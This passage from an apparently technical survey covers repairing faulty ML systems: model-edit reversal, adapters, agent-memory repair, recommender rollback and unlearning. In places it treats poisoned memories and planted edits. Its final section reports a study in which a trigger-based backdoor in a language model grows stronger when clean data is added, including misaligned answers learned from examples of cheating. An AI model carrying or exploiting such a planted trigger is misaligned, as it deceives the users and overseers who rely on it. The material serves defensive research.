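A more targeted method is to train a copy of the model on examples of the unwanted behaviour, then subtract a multiple of the resulting weight change from the model in use. Rezaei et al. and Mozafari et al. both repaired corrupted models this way. The method preserves the model's other learning only if the weight change contains little except the unwanted behaviour. If the examples are rude replies that also happen to be short, subtracting the change may make the model's replies longer as well as more polite. Training one copy on the rude replies and another on short, polite ones, then subtracting only the difference between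 the two copies, should reduce this problem.

### Editing stored facts

Model editing changes what a language model says about a particular fact, such as who holds an office. The most common approach treats a weight matrix W inside the model as a lookup table. The model's internal signal for the subject is a key k, and the matrix turns it into a value Wk, which leads to the answer. To make k produce a new value v, the simplest edit is

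W_new = W + (v − Wk) kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The edit also changes the output for any other key j by (v − Wk) · (kᵀj)/(kᵀk), which is zero only if the two keys are orthogonal. If (kᵀj)/(kᵀk) is 0.1, the output for j changes by a tenth as much as the output for k. Practical editing methods reduce this interference by taking the keys of existing knowledge into account, but it can add up over many edits.

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage over 10,000 edits made one at a time. Editing methods that ignored earlier edits typically failed after a few hundred. Methods that protected earlier edits lasted for thousands, though on one Llama model even AlphaEdit, a leading method of this type, had failed by about 2,000. An operator making 100 corrections a day would reach 2,000 edits in under three weeks.

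The team's own method gives the same weights, at every step, as making all the edits so far at once from the original model. With equal weighting of old and new knowledge, its update is

A_new = A + kkᵀ

W_new = W + (v − Wk) kᵀ A_new⁻¹

This is recursive least squares again, with A⁻¹ in place of Γ. The matrix A starts from the keys of the knowledge to preserve, so edits change the weights less in the directions of those keys. Liu and colleagues prove that the size of the weights has a fixed upper limit under their method. The limit grows with the logarithm of the number of edits for editors that protect earlier edits, and in proportion to that number for editors that don't. The exact match with editing everything at once holds for a single layer or for several layers edited independently, but in many editors, changes in one layer affect the next.

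| Qwen3-8B, CounterFact edits | After 1,000 edits | After 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that succeed | 98.8% | 91.3% |
| Also succeed when reworded | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| Unrelated prompts with unchanged output | 11.3% | 8.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU test) | 72.5% | 70.5% |

The model kept its general abilities, but after 1,000 edits its output had already changed on most of the unrelated prompts. On another set of facts, ZsRE, its output stayed the same for about 38% of unrelated prompts. An operator who tested only general abilities would have missed this interference.

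Researchers offer two explanations for why other editors eventually collapse, and both could be correct. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, found that general abilities depend on a few dominant directions in the weight matrices, and that repeated edits gradually disrupt these directions. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) looks at the model's internal signals. In directions where these signals are normally tiny, a small edit is a large relative change, and repeated edits also shift the directions themselves.

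Some editors avoid collapse. Zhang and colleagues largely preserved general abilities through up to 20,000 edits by protecting the dominant directions. *HiEdit* (2026) also reports strong general performance at 20,000 edits, while most of the editors it was compared with declined sharply after 5,000. In *BetaEdit* (2026), every editor tested stayed effective through 10,000 edits once it had a particular protection for earlier edits. The choice of editor therefore matters a great deal to an operator who plans to use editing as a routine repair.

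### Undoing some edits and keeping others

An edit can be the fault, for example if an attacker planted it. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tries to undo chosen edits without the original model or the editing history. The method splits the edited matrix into components and learns which entries of the largest components to shrink, so that the model's answers about the chosen facts move towards those of a rough reconstruction of the original model.

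In the main tests, 100 edits were made and 50 of them were then reversed. The table compares the proposed method with removing the largest components entirely and with using AlphaEdit to edit the 50 facts back. The percentages show how often the model's next word matched the original model's for the reversed facts and the edited model's for the other 50.

| Model, editor and facts | Repair | Reversed facts match the original | Other edits kept |
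|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ROME, CounterFact | Remove largest components | 84% | 31% |
| | Edit back | 81% | 94% |
| | Selective shrinking | 84% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B, MEMIT, ZsRE | Remove largest components | 98% | 23% |
| | Edit back | 98% | 56% |
| | Selective shrinking | 97% | 85% |
| Llama-3-8B, MEMIT, CounterFact | Remove largest components | 61% | 24% |
| | Edit back | 59% | 77% |
| | Selective shrinking | 59% | 55% |

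Removing the largest components destroys most of the good edits. Neither of the other methods is consistently better, and in the Llama case both leave many of the edits chosen for removal in place or damage the others. Jiang and colleagues also assume that a detector has already identified the bad edits.

In the method by Liu and colleagues, the total weight change depends on the edits only through two sums, each with one term per edit. An operator who keeps records can subtract a bad edit's terms from both sums and recalculate, which gives the weights the model would have had without that edit. As with the averages in the previous section, removal is exact because the order of the edits doesn't matter. This holds under the same conditions in which the method's result matches editing everything at once.

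### Keeping new learning in removable adapters

Engineers can also plan for removal by keeping new learning separate from the start. An adapter is a small set of extra weights attached to a fixed base model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds BA to a layer's weights W, where B and A are narrow matrices. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a typical adapter might add 66,000 weights to the original 16.8 million. Training changes only the adapter, which engineers can unload at any time.

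Konduru proposes a measure of how completely such a rollback works, the recoverability factor:

RF = 1 − D(original, after rollback) / D(original, adapted)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two models differ in the probabilities they give to possible outputs. If adaptation creates a divergence of 2.0 and rollback reduces it to 0.5, then RF = 0.75. An RF of 1 means the original behaviour has fully returned.

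In tests on Qwen2.5 models, unloading the adapter gave an RF of 1 at every size. For models whose own weights had changed, Konduru reports an RF of 0 in one comparison and between 10% and 40% in another, which is hard to reconcile. Adapters score 1 by design because the base model never changes. The models with changed weights had no saved copy to restore, but if they had, they would also have scored 1. RF is more useful for checking that no other part of the learned state, such as a memory file, still carries the behaviour.

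RF also doesn't measure whether the adaptation was worth keeping. Suppose a single adapter holds everything the system in the two-number example has learned since day 59. Unloading it discards any useful adaptation along with the rest and returns the state to (1.0, 0.4). RF is then perfect, but the error is 0.25, the same as after a full rollback.

Using several adapters limits this loss if they are divided along the same lines as the faults. With one adapter per user, an operator can remove what a malicious user taught the system without affecting anyone else. With one per task, an operator can undo a fault in a coding task without losing what the system learned about translation. Adapters for separate periods suit faults with a clear start and end, but later adapters can depend on earlier ones. Suppose the sensor fault ended on day 64, one adapter covers days 60 to 64, and another covers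 the days since. If they hold (0.2, 0.6) and (0.5, 0), removing the first gives the correct state. But the later adapter was trained while the earlier one was active, so it may have learned to cancel half the damage to *b* and hold (0.5, −0.3) instead. Removing the earlier adapter would then leave *b* at 0.1 instead of 0.4, and engineers would have to retrain the later adapter too.

*Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (2026) gives each edit its own adapter, with a key that determines which inputs use it. In the examples reported, deleting a key brought back the wrong answer that the edit had corrected and left the other edits working. The design depends on matching inputs to the right keys, because an input that matches the wrong key gets the wrong adapter.

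### Removing bad entries from an agent's memory

An operator can delete a bad note from an agent's memory, but the agent may already have used it to write others. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to summaries, saved tool outputs and learned skills after their source is deleted, corrected or made obsolete. In six existing memory systems, between 70% and 94% of the affected items stayed available, and more than 92% of the agents' later actions relied on invalid information.

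The repair first withdraws everything that depends on the bad source. It then rebuilds what it can from valid sources, tests each rebuilt item, and restores only those that pass. An item that depends on another must wait until the other is repaired. This cuts the use of invalid memories to zero, but only if the system has recorded every dependency. Much of the withdrawn material never comes back. In tests with software tools, the repair restored 45% of the potentially repairable items after a correction and 22% after a deletion. In tests of long-running memory, only 5% returned after a deletion, because most of the affected items couldn't be rebuilt without the deleted source. Attempting every possible repair restored little more and used more resources.

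*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* also repairs the task that the bad memory affected. Its method records which memories, claims and tool results each step relied on. Given the faulty memories, it traces everything that depended on them, keeps any step that has at least one independent source, and reruns the affected steps that matter to the answer. The researchers tested it on 150 invented cases in shopping, travel and customer support. In the table, a repair counts as lasting if the agent still answered correctly when given the same request again with the repaired memory.

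| Repair | Answer corrected | Lasting repair | Harmless memories kept | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase all memory | 41% | 33% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Delete every memory the agent had retrieved | 34% | 19% | 79% | 4.1 |
| Let a language model decide what to redo | 77% | 68% | 100% | 9.8 |
| Trace dependencies, rerun affected steps | 85% | 63% | 100% | 5.7 |
| Trace dependencies, rerun nearly all steps | 84% | 78% | 100% | 24.0 |

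Tracing with limited reruns corrected the most answers, but over a quarter of those corrections failed on the repeat. The failure rate was highest, at 78%, for outdated records that should already have been deleted or updated. Rerunning nearly everything made the repairs last but cost four times as much. The limited version may be enough for a single urgent answer, but the extra calls are probably justified for an agent that will use the same memory for months.

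The tests are easier than real use in two ways. The researchers told each method which memories were faulty, and 141 of the 143 derived memories had some independent support, so the cases hardly tested the removal of derived errors. Still, the tests provide the kind of recovery figures that *Always-On Agents* found missing. The subject is also new, since none of the pre-2025 works in that survey offered any rollback, and 9.5% of those from 2026 did.

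All this tracing relies on good records. *MemTX* (2026), which also follows a retracted memory to everything derived from it, acknowledges that it can't repair a derivation nobody recorded. It treats actions separately from notes. If an agent issued a refund because of a false belief about eligibility, the system flags the refund as an effect it can't undo. For a reversible action, it logs an obligation to compensate but doesn't reverse the action. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) stores the grounds for each conclusion when the agent writes it, so the agent can later recheck those grounds instead of everything. In the main test, this was nearly as safe as checking everything and took 37% fewer checks, provided the agent had recorded its reasons.

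If nobody knows which entries are bad, an operator has to find them first. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) describes a method that weakly probes an agent's memories to expose poisoned ones, then suppresses those and keeps the rest. The paper reports a 93% task success rate for a group of cooperating agents under attack.

The alternative is to return the whole memory to an earlier version. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) saves a snapshot at every write and lets users ask for a rollback in ordinary language, such as "undo the update about my address". Restoring a snapshot works much better than telling the model to ignore what it has learned since. On questions about long conversations, a Llama model scored 36% after a restore and 2% with the instruction alone. But the system chose exactly the right version only 21% of the time on one benchmark and 33% on another. It also deletes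 all later versions after a rollback, so a wrong choice can permanently destroy good memories. Users should see the proposed version before the system restores it, and the system should keep a copy of the current memory until they confirm that the repair worked.

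## Repairing recommender systems

Recommender systems provide much of the production evidence on how much a rollback might hurt performance, because companies measure how quickly a model gets worse when it stops learning. Recommenders also store most of what they learn in separate rows, one for each user or item, so engineers can restore some rows and leave the rest alone. But a recommender's training data comes from its own earlier choices, so a fault can return after a repair.

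### How a recommender learns from a stream

A recommender predicts whether someone will click on a video by combining the embeddings for that user and that video. Each embedding is one row in a table, while the layers that turn rows into a prediction are shared across all users and items. After the user clicks or scrolls past, training adjusts the two rows and the shared layers. A row therefore learns only from interactions with its own user or item, while the shared layers learn from all interactions.

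*QuickUpdate* (Matam, Ramezani and colleagues, 2024) reports that embedding tables make up more than 99% of a large model at Meta. The tables are too big for one machine, so each server holds one part, called a shard.

New learning reaches users quickly. *CS3* (2026) describes a production system that often takes about 30 minutes to show an item, wait for the response, learn from it and update the live model. Meta's *Model Freshness Systems at Scale* (2025) reports that the company cut the delay between training and serving from 3–6 hours to about a minute. *Ekko* (Sima, Fu and colleagues, 2022) describes a system at Tencent that cut this delay to 2.4 seconds.

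The parts of a model don't all need the same treatment. Liu and colleagues' Monolith system at ByteDance sends out changed embeddings within minutes but updates its shared layers only once a day. The share of parameters that changes also varies greatly between models. In ten minutes, training changed 4.3% of the parameters in one of Tencent's busier models and 58% in a model at Meta. Restoring only the changed parameters would therefore save far more work in the Tencent model.

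### What an old model costs

*Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) reports an early measurement of how a model's age affects its click predictions. Facebook trained models on one day of data and tested them on the six days that followed. It scored them by normalised entropy, which is a model's log loss divided by the log loss from always predicting the average click rate. Log loss is a penalty that grows as a model gives a lower probability to what actually happened, so lower normalised entropy is better. Predictions got worse as the delay grew, and training daily instead of weekly lowered normalised entropy by about 1%.

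In 2022, Liu and colleagues measured how shorter delays affect AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen clicked item above a randomly chosen unclicked one. Guessing gives 50%. They trained a model on five days of public advertising data from the company Criteo and let it keep learning through the next two. Its AUC was 79.66% with updates every five hours and 79.80% with updates every half-hour, compared with about 79.4% without updates. In a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, online training improved daily AUC by 14% to 18% over batch training. Liu and colleagues don't explain why this gain was so much larger, or how old the batch-trained model was, so the live result is a poor guide to how much a particular delay lowers AUC.

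More recent estimates also vary widely. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared a model left without updates for an hour with one updated every ten minutes. The model without updates had an average AUC over the hour that was 1.29% lower on ByteDance's production data, 2.24% lower on Criteo data and 0.19% lower on another public dataset. The Criteo loss is much larger than any in the Monolith simulation. One possible reason is that Yu and colleagues started each round from a checkpoint made on the first day, so the updates may have helped partly by giving an undertrained model more data.

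In *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking*, Ovchinnikov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) measured how much Yandex's ad ranking worsens when parts of the system are out of date. A large model condenses each user's history into a stored vector, which a smaller model combines with the user's latest actions. They score the system by the log loss it saves per click, expressed as a percentage. The production design saves 11.7 points in search advertising. Using five-day-old stored vectors reduced the saving by 0.38 points, and using a six-month-old large model reduced it by 3.40.

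Ovchinnikov and colleagues conclude that retraining the model matters much more than refreshing the vectors, but their two tests cover very different periods. If both losses built up steadily, the vectors lost about 0.076 points a day, four times the model's loss of about 0.019. On that estimate, returning the large model to a version from a week earlier would lose only about 0.13 points.

Even short delays in training data can change how long people use a recommender system. In a 15-day test at Tencent, Sima and colleagues delayed one model's training data by 20 minutes. Users whose model did not have this added delay spent 1.68% more time browsing videos. Accuracy gains are a less reliable guide to revenue. Yu and colleagues cite industry studies in which AUC gains of 0.03% to 0.07% raised revenue by 0.4% to 2.4%, and use them to predict revenue gains for their own system. But when Yandex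 introduced its new system, clicks rose by similar amounts in search advertising (2.87%) and on its wider advertising network (2.59%), while revenue rose by 2.26% in search advertising and only 0.43% on the network.

These studies probably understate how long a rollback's effects last. In most of them, a separate training system already holds the fresh parameters, so accuracy recovers as soon as an update arrives. After a fault, the fresh parameters are contaminated, so the restored model has to learn the missing period again.

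### Restoring only the failed shard

When a server crashes during training, the usual response is full recovery, in which every server returns to the last checkpoint and repeats the work done since then. Partial recovery restores only the failed server's shard from its older snapshot and lets the other servers continue, so the model then contains rows from different points in training.

Liu and colleagues estimate how much learning ByteDance loses to server failures when it saves snapshots once a day. Suppose 1,000 servers share the embedding tables, and each has a 0.01% chance of failing on any day. One server then fails about every ten days. If the service has 15 million daily users spread evenly across the servers, each failure erases up to a day's learning about 15,000 of them. That is 0.1% of users on the day of the crash, or 0.01% averaged over the ten days. The average loss is even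 smaller, because a crash comes, on average, about half a day after the last snapshot.

*CPR* (Maeng, Bharuka and colleagues, 2020) studied the same trade-off at Facebook, where training jobs failed every 14 to 30 hours on average. Saving checkpoints and recovering from failures took up 12% of training time, or 1,156 machine-years across 17,000 jobs in one month.

Their system, CPR, lets engineers choose how much learning they are willing to lose, then calculates how often to save. Its measure is the portion of lost samples, the share of the training data whose effect on the model disappears:

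expected portion lost = 0.5 × T_save / (T_fail × N)

T_save is the time between checkpoints, T_fail is the average time between failures, and 1/N is the share of the embedding tables that each failure erases. With a checkpoint every 4 hours, a failure every 10 hours and a quarter of the tables lost each time, the expected loss is 0.5 × 4/(10 × 4), or 5%. If the required checkpoints would take too much time, CPR returns to full recovery.

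CPR can also save some rows more often than others. Maeng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.983 between how often training used a row and how much the row changed. One version of CPR therefore counts how often training uses each row. It divides each interval into eight parts and saves the most used eighth of the rows in each part, instead of saving every row at the end of the interval.

In simulations with two failures per training run, CPR cut the time spent on checkpoints and recovery from more than 8% to less than 0.7%. AUC fell by 0.0003 without the priority for busy rows, which reduced the drop to at most 0.0002 on one dataset and eliminated it on the other. In a test on a production cluster with one deliberate failure, that time fell from 12.5% to 1%, and training loss was no worse. This result agrees with the simulations, but one failure is limited evidence.

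Extra training doesn't always repair the damage. Recommenders tend to overfit when trained on the same data twice, and in one of the experiments, further training passes never closed the gap left by a careless partial recovery.

### Rolling back only what changed

Sima and colleagues use a related idea to handle bad updates in their recommender system, Ekko. Ekko sends updates to users without testing them first, so it needs a fast way to undo them. It runs a baseline model, trained on data several minutes behind, on less than 1% of traffic. If the live model starts to perform worse than the baseline, recent updates probably caused the drop. Ekko then moves users to a healthy model and begins a rollback.

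Separate "witness" servers receive every update but hold the updates in a log until the monitor classifies the model as healthy. The servers can therefore identify the parameters that have changed since the last healthy state and restore only those. In one test, returning a model to its state a minute earlier took 6.4 seconds, compared with 1,157 seconds for reloading the whole model. Neither figure includes the time needed to detect the fault.

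The advantage shrinks with age because more parameters change. The detection method also depends on the fault being sudden. If a fault builds up over weeks, a baseline that is a few minutes behind will have learned nearly all of it too, and the comparison will show almost no difference.

### Why a crash is easier to tolerate than a concentrated fault

A crash erases recent learning, but the remaining rows hold values that were correct a few hours earlier, and engineers know which server failed and when. A learned fault puts wrong values into the rows, and engineers may not know which rows are affected.

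Crashes and faults also distribute damage differently. Systems such as Ekko assign rows to shards by hashing, which scatters them almost at random, so a crash affects a cross-section of users and items. Suppose the most popular 0.1% of videos receive 20% of all views. A crash that erases recent learning about a random 0.1% of videos would affect about 0.1% of views on average, while a fault in the most popular 0.1% would affect 20%. CPR's formula can't distinguish these cases because it counts lost samples regardless of which users or items they came from.

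A fault can also be severe for a small group and barely visible in the average. If the system becomes useless for speakers of a language that 0.1% of users speak, overall accuracy will hardly change. *Trinity* (2026), a recommender for users with little history, partly addresses this problem. It replaces its checkpoint only if the new one improves overall AUC and does not move the ratio of actual to predicted clicks in the new users' part of the service much further from 1. This kind of check protects only the groups whose results are measured separately.

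Scattering the rows also makes a concentrated fault harder to repair. If a spam campaign promotes 5,000 items in a system with 100,000 shards, like Tencent's, those items will be spread across nearly 4,900 shards. Restoring any one shard would repair almost none of them, so engineers need to restore rows by item, wherever they are stored.

Restoring the promoted items' rows from an older checkpoint still leaves some of the damage, because the rows of users who clicked on those items and the shared layers have also changed. Meta found that many of its models keep their prediction quality while running on a mixture of old and new parameters, but the mixtures it tested lasted about half an hour. The result isn't strong evidence that today's user rows would work well with item rows from last month.

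### Removing interactions from a recommender

If engineers know which interactions caused the fault, they can try to make the model unlearn them. SISA, an unlearning method that trains separate models on separate parts of the data, suits recommenders poorly because it divides the data at random. A recommender learns about one person partly from others with similar tastes, and a random division separates these people.

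RecEraser, which Chen and colleagues published in 2022, tries to keep such people together. It works in four steps:

1. It groups similar users, items or interactions into partitions of roughly equal size.
2. It trains a separate model on each partition.
3. It trains an attention network to decide how much weight each model should have for a particular user and item.
4. To delete an interaction, it retrains the model for that partition and then the network that combines the models.

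*Recommendation Unlearning via Matrix Correction* (2023) points out that any partition of the data still loses some information about shared tastes, and that even one deletion leads to a lot of retraining because the combining stage needs all the data. An initial training stage also uses all the data, so any groups that depend on it may still reflect a deleted record unless engineers form them again. This weakens the claim to complete removal.

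*On the Effectiveness of Unlearning in Session-Based Recommendation* (2023) found that using more partitions makes each deletion faster but the recommendations worse. Deletions scattered across partitions remove most of the speed advantage. If 100 randomly chosen interactions are deleted from 10 equal partitions, the chance that every model needs retraining is about 99.97%. Spam might be easier for RecEraser to handle because accounts that behave alike may end up in the same partition. Later versions mainly simplify the final stage. *A Survey on Recommendation Unlearning* (2024) describes UltraRE, which replaces the attention network with logistic regression, and LASER, which trains the models in sequence to improve accuracy.

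Other methods adjust the trained model directly. In *ERASE*, Lubitzsch, de Rijke and Schelter (2026) tested seven of these methods on nine datasets. They left out RecEraser because its running time depends on the size of the whole training set. They also criticise an earlier benchmark, CURE4Rec, for deleting up to 5% of the data at once, when real requests are usually small and frequent. The methods in CURE4Rec were only about ten times as fast as retraining.

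In one test, Lubitzsch and colleagues added fake interactions equal to 1% of the training data, then removed them in batches of 256 spam accounts. They compared each repaired model with one retrained without the spam, using a score that is higher when the items people chose appear nearer the top of the list. The table gives the percentage difference in score for five of the methods on two datasets of shopping baskets, one of online-shop visits and one of music listening.

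| Method | Dunnhumby baskets | Ta-Feng baskets | RSC15 shop visits | NowP music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCIF: Newton-style step on selected parameters | +5.1 | −1.2 | 0.0 | −4.6 |
| CEU: added noise, then an influence-function step | Not applicable | −0.7 | −50.8 | Not applicable |
| Fanchuan: blur the unwanted answers, then retrain on good data | +9.9 | −7.1 | −22.8 | −17.0 |
| Kookmin: reset some parameters, then retrain on good data | +4.9 | −2.1 | −20.5 | −34.7 |
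| Seif: add noise to all parameters, then retrain on good data | +2.7 | −11.6 | −99.9 | −23.3 |

SCIF, which was designed for recommenders, was the most consistent method. The general-purpose methods often got worse as requests accumulated, and Seif left the model of shop visits almost useless. Because the score measures overall quality, the positive figures don't prove that a method removed spam better than retraining did. Extra training on good data could raise the score while a promoted item still appeared too often.

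A second test measured more directly how completely each method forgot. Users asked the system to forget their interactions with sensitive items, such as alcohol for someone with an addiction, and Lubitzsch and colleagues counted how many of these users still had such items in their top 20 recommendations. On film ratings, every method came within 1.5 percentage points of retraining or did better. On grocery orders from Instacart, the share of these users who still got sensitive recommendations was 23 to 52 percentage points higher than with retraining for every method that ran successfully.

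Speed is another obstacle. Lubitzsch and colleagues interviewed team leaders at European companies, where deletions take effect only at the next weekly or monthly retraining. Retraining can take a day. They set a target of 1,000 times the speed of retraining with at most a 1% loss of effectiveness, and most of the methods missed it. A company repairing a spam attack may not need to be that fast, because it has no legal deadline and can suppress the spam by other means while it retrains.

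### How contaminated logs rebuild the fault

Suppose a service shows 1,000 videos a day, half about cooking and half about sport, and people click on 10% of each. The service sets each day's mix in proportion to the previous day's clicks. A fault then cuts cooking to 100 views.

| | Cooking | Sport |
|---|---|---|
| Views during the fault | 100 | 900 |
| Clicks | 10 | 90 |
| Share of clicks | 10% | 90% |
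| Clicks per view | 10% | 10% |

Cooking receives 10% of the clicks, so it gets 100 views again the next day and the day after. If engineers restore a checkpoint with an even mix and then train it on these logs, cooking's share falls back to 10%, even though every record is accurate.

A system that learned clicks per view would avoid this, because the rate is the same for both subjects. But it would have to log what it showed as well as what people clicked, and it would still learn little about a subject it rarely showed. Many recommenders learn partly from clicks alone. Ovchinnikov and colleagues, for example, first train their model to predict the next item each user will click, which depends both on what the user likes and on what earlier versions of the system showed.

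People tend to click on whatever is at the top. To correct for this, the model learns from the true position of each past advertisement but scores every new one as if it were at the top. Together with a higher learning rate, this correction added 4 points to the reduction in log loss, more than any other change to the training. The correction can't account for advertisements that the system never showed.

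Reweighting the records or collecting some data at random can help with the wider problem, as described earlier. Recommenders also have three less obvious routes by which contaminated data can return:

- **Late responses.** Someone may buy an item days after seeing it, and Monolith stores the original details so that it can match the two. Training examples from the faulty period therefore keep arriving after the rollback. Engineers need to filter them by when the system showed the item, not by when the user responded.
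- **User histories.** Yandex's large model condenses up to 8,192 of a user's past actions into the stored vector, and the smaller model reads the most recent ones when it makes a prediction. If a faulty recommender influenced those actions, they affect the restored system's predictions even if it never trains on them.
- **Stored results.** Yandex recalculates a user's vector when the user clicks on an advertisement, and recalculates the others once a week. After a rollback, vectors from the faulty model could stay in use for days unless engineers recalculate them all.

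Deleting the whole faulty period from people's histories would also delete evidence of real changes in their interests. A compromise is to keep the actions that users started themselves, such as searches, and give less weight to clicks on recommendations. In the Yandex data, searches make up about 40% of the recorded events, so this could preserve a good deal of the history.

### What a rollback can cost in safety

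A recommender also learns what not to show. If people skip or report the items in a spam campaign, the system may learn to rank them lower, and a rollback to before the campaign would erase that defence. The freshness studies described here measure predictions, clicks, viewing time and revenue, so they don't directly estimate how much more spam or harmful content people would see after such a rollback.

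Average accuracy is a poor substitute, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a service makes 10 million recommendations a day, and its current model limits a spam campaign to 0.1% of them. Last week's version would allow it 2%. If the restored model took six hours to relearn the defence, people would see about 47,500 extra spam recommendations. More than 98% of recommendations would be unaffected, so average accuracy might hardly change.

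A rollback can also harm people who have asked for data to be deleted, since the old checkpoint may predate their requests. For example, someone with an alcohol addiction might start seeing recommendations for alcohol again. Operators therefore need to keep these requests outside the model and reapply them after every rollback.

The same separation works for other defences. Engineers can keep a blocklist or a separate spam filter current while they roll the ranking model back a week. They should also test the restored model on recent spam and reported content. Some learned defences may not be worth keeping. If a group of users made false reports to suppress a rival's videos, what the system learned from those reports is part of the fault.

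Meta lets the teams that own its models choose how carefully to test updates. The most cautious option takes tens of minutes of testing, followed by a 15-minute trial on 10% of the serving machines. The fastest sends updates immediately after basic checks and relies on a quick rollback if they fail. Meta notes that this option assumes failures are rare and the benefits of fresh updates outweigh the damage. That trade-off may be reasonable for a small loss of clicks, which later gains can make up for. It is harder to justify when a failure exposes someone to serious harm, because better recommendations for other people don't compensate that person.

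## Letting the system learn again, and checking the repair

A repaired system can run for a while with its learning off, but its model becomes outdated as users' interests shift and parts wear out. Before turning learning back on, engineers need to know that the repair worked and that new training won't undo it.

### Three sets of tests

A repair can remove nearly everything else along with the fault, as gradient difference did on the RESTOR questions. Engineers therefore need three separate sets of tests: one that reproduces the fault, one that covers the adaptation they want to keep under current conditions, and one that covers older abilities, including those nobody has needed recently. In the two-number example, freezing passes a test of *a* and fails a test of *b*, and rollback does the opposite.

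Tests of older abilities are the easiest to skip, because they are large and slow and seem unrelated to the fault. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports a search for a warning sign that is quicker to check during the fine-tuning of language models. The researchers tracked how far the parameters moved and how well the model was learning the new task, but neither measure distinguished training runs that destroyed older abilities from those that preserved them. The forgetting also began early, so stopping sooner wouldn't have prevented it.

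A small change in the average success rate can hide many changes in individual results. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for updating the software that plans a self-driving car's path, measured how often an update changed the result in scenarios it wasn't meant to affect. In the main experiment, updates to one planner changed 26% to 29% of these results between success and failure, while the average success rate fell by only 0.6 to 6 percentage points. With 1,000 scenarios, for example, 125 might newly succeed and 155 newly fail, for a net loss of 3 points. Engineers should review the 155 new failures, since they may include the situations that matter most.

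The comparison also needs the right starting point. Continual-learning researchers usually measure forgetting from the moment a model finishes learning a task. By that measure, the planner's score in simulated driving fell by a negligible 0.007. Measured from the original checkpoint, it fell by 0.135, because nearly all the damage happened while the planner was learning the new scenarios. A repaired system should therefore be compared with both the last version that worked properly and the faulty version, which may still hold the useful adaptation.

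The tests have to run on the complete system. *Does Continual Anomaly Detection Require Continual Training?* (2026), a study of models that spot defective products, points out that predictions can change even when the weights don't. Changing the stored examples of normal products or sending an image to a different detector can alter the result.

### How many trials are enough

If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

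p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 300 trials produce no failures, the upper 95% bound on the failure rate, p, is 0.0099, or about 1%. With no failures in n trials, the bound is approximately 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure among 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Three hundred short clips from one flight share the same weather, pilot and aircraft, so they may provide little more evidence than a handful of separate flights. The trials also have to resemble the conditions in which the system will work, because a bound of 1% in calm air can't be assumed to hold in turbulence.

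Passing the trials is also weaker evidence when engineers have tested several repairs. A repair with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 trials. If engineers try ten different repairs with this failure rate, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass. They can guard against this by reserving a final set of trials for the repair they choose.

Tests of retained abilities need a different calculation, since even a healthy system will fail some of them. Suppose an update changes 28% of results, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. Testing 1,000 scenarios then gives a margin of error of about 3.3 percentage points on the net change, so a real loss of 2 points could easily go unnoticed.

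### Whether clean training cures a fault

After an imperfect repair, further learning from good data may correct the remaining effects of a sensor fault, but it is a much less reliable way to remove a hidden trigger.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that clean data can make poisoned data more effective. In their main experiment, a language model told to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy trained on those lists alone still answered in English. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the trained copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

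They found the same pattern in three other experiments, two with language models and one with a small image classifier.

| Behaviour when the trigger is present | Poisoned data alone | With clean data added |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Writes as if in the 19th century, after training on old bird names | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Gives misaligned answers, after training on examples of cheating | 6.7% | 15.7% |
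| Reads an unrelated digit as a 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned records, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name Michael) always occur together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. It attributes the behaviour mostly to the task, which doesn't come up in ordinary conversation. Clean lists show that the task doesn't call for German, which leaves the name. The predicted strength of the backdoor is

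L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean records, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists attributing the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned records alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean records raises it to 0.76, while unrelated records (q = 0) leave it at 0.03.

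This matters for filtered replay, which trains on a large amount of clean data plus any bad records the filter missed. A filter that caught 90% of the 5,000 poisoned lists would leave 500. When mixed with 100,000 clean lists, 500 poisoned lists produced German answers 18% of the time, while 400 produced none. The threshold varied with the training settings, so it isn't a safe limit for other systems. Testing only the leftover records could be misleading, since they may have almost no effect without the clean data.

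The effect disappeared when Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the training examples. Engineers might therefore reduce the risk by removing tags, templates and other marks of a record's source before they mix data. This is harder when the system needs to read the trigger.

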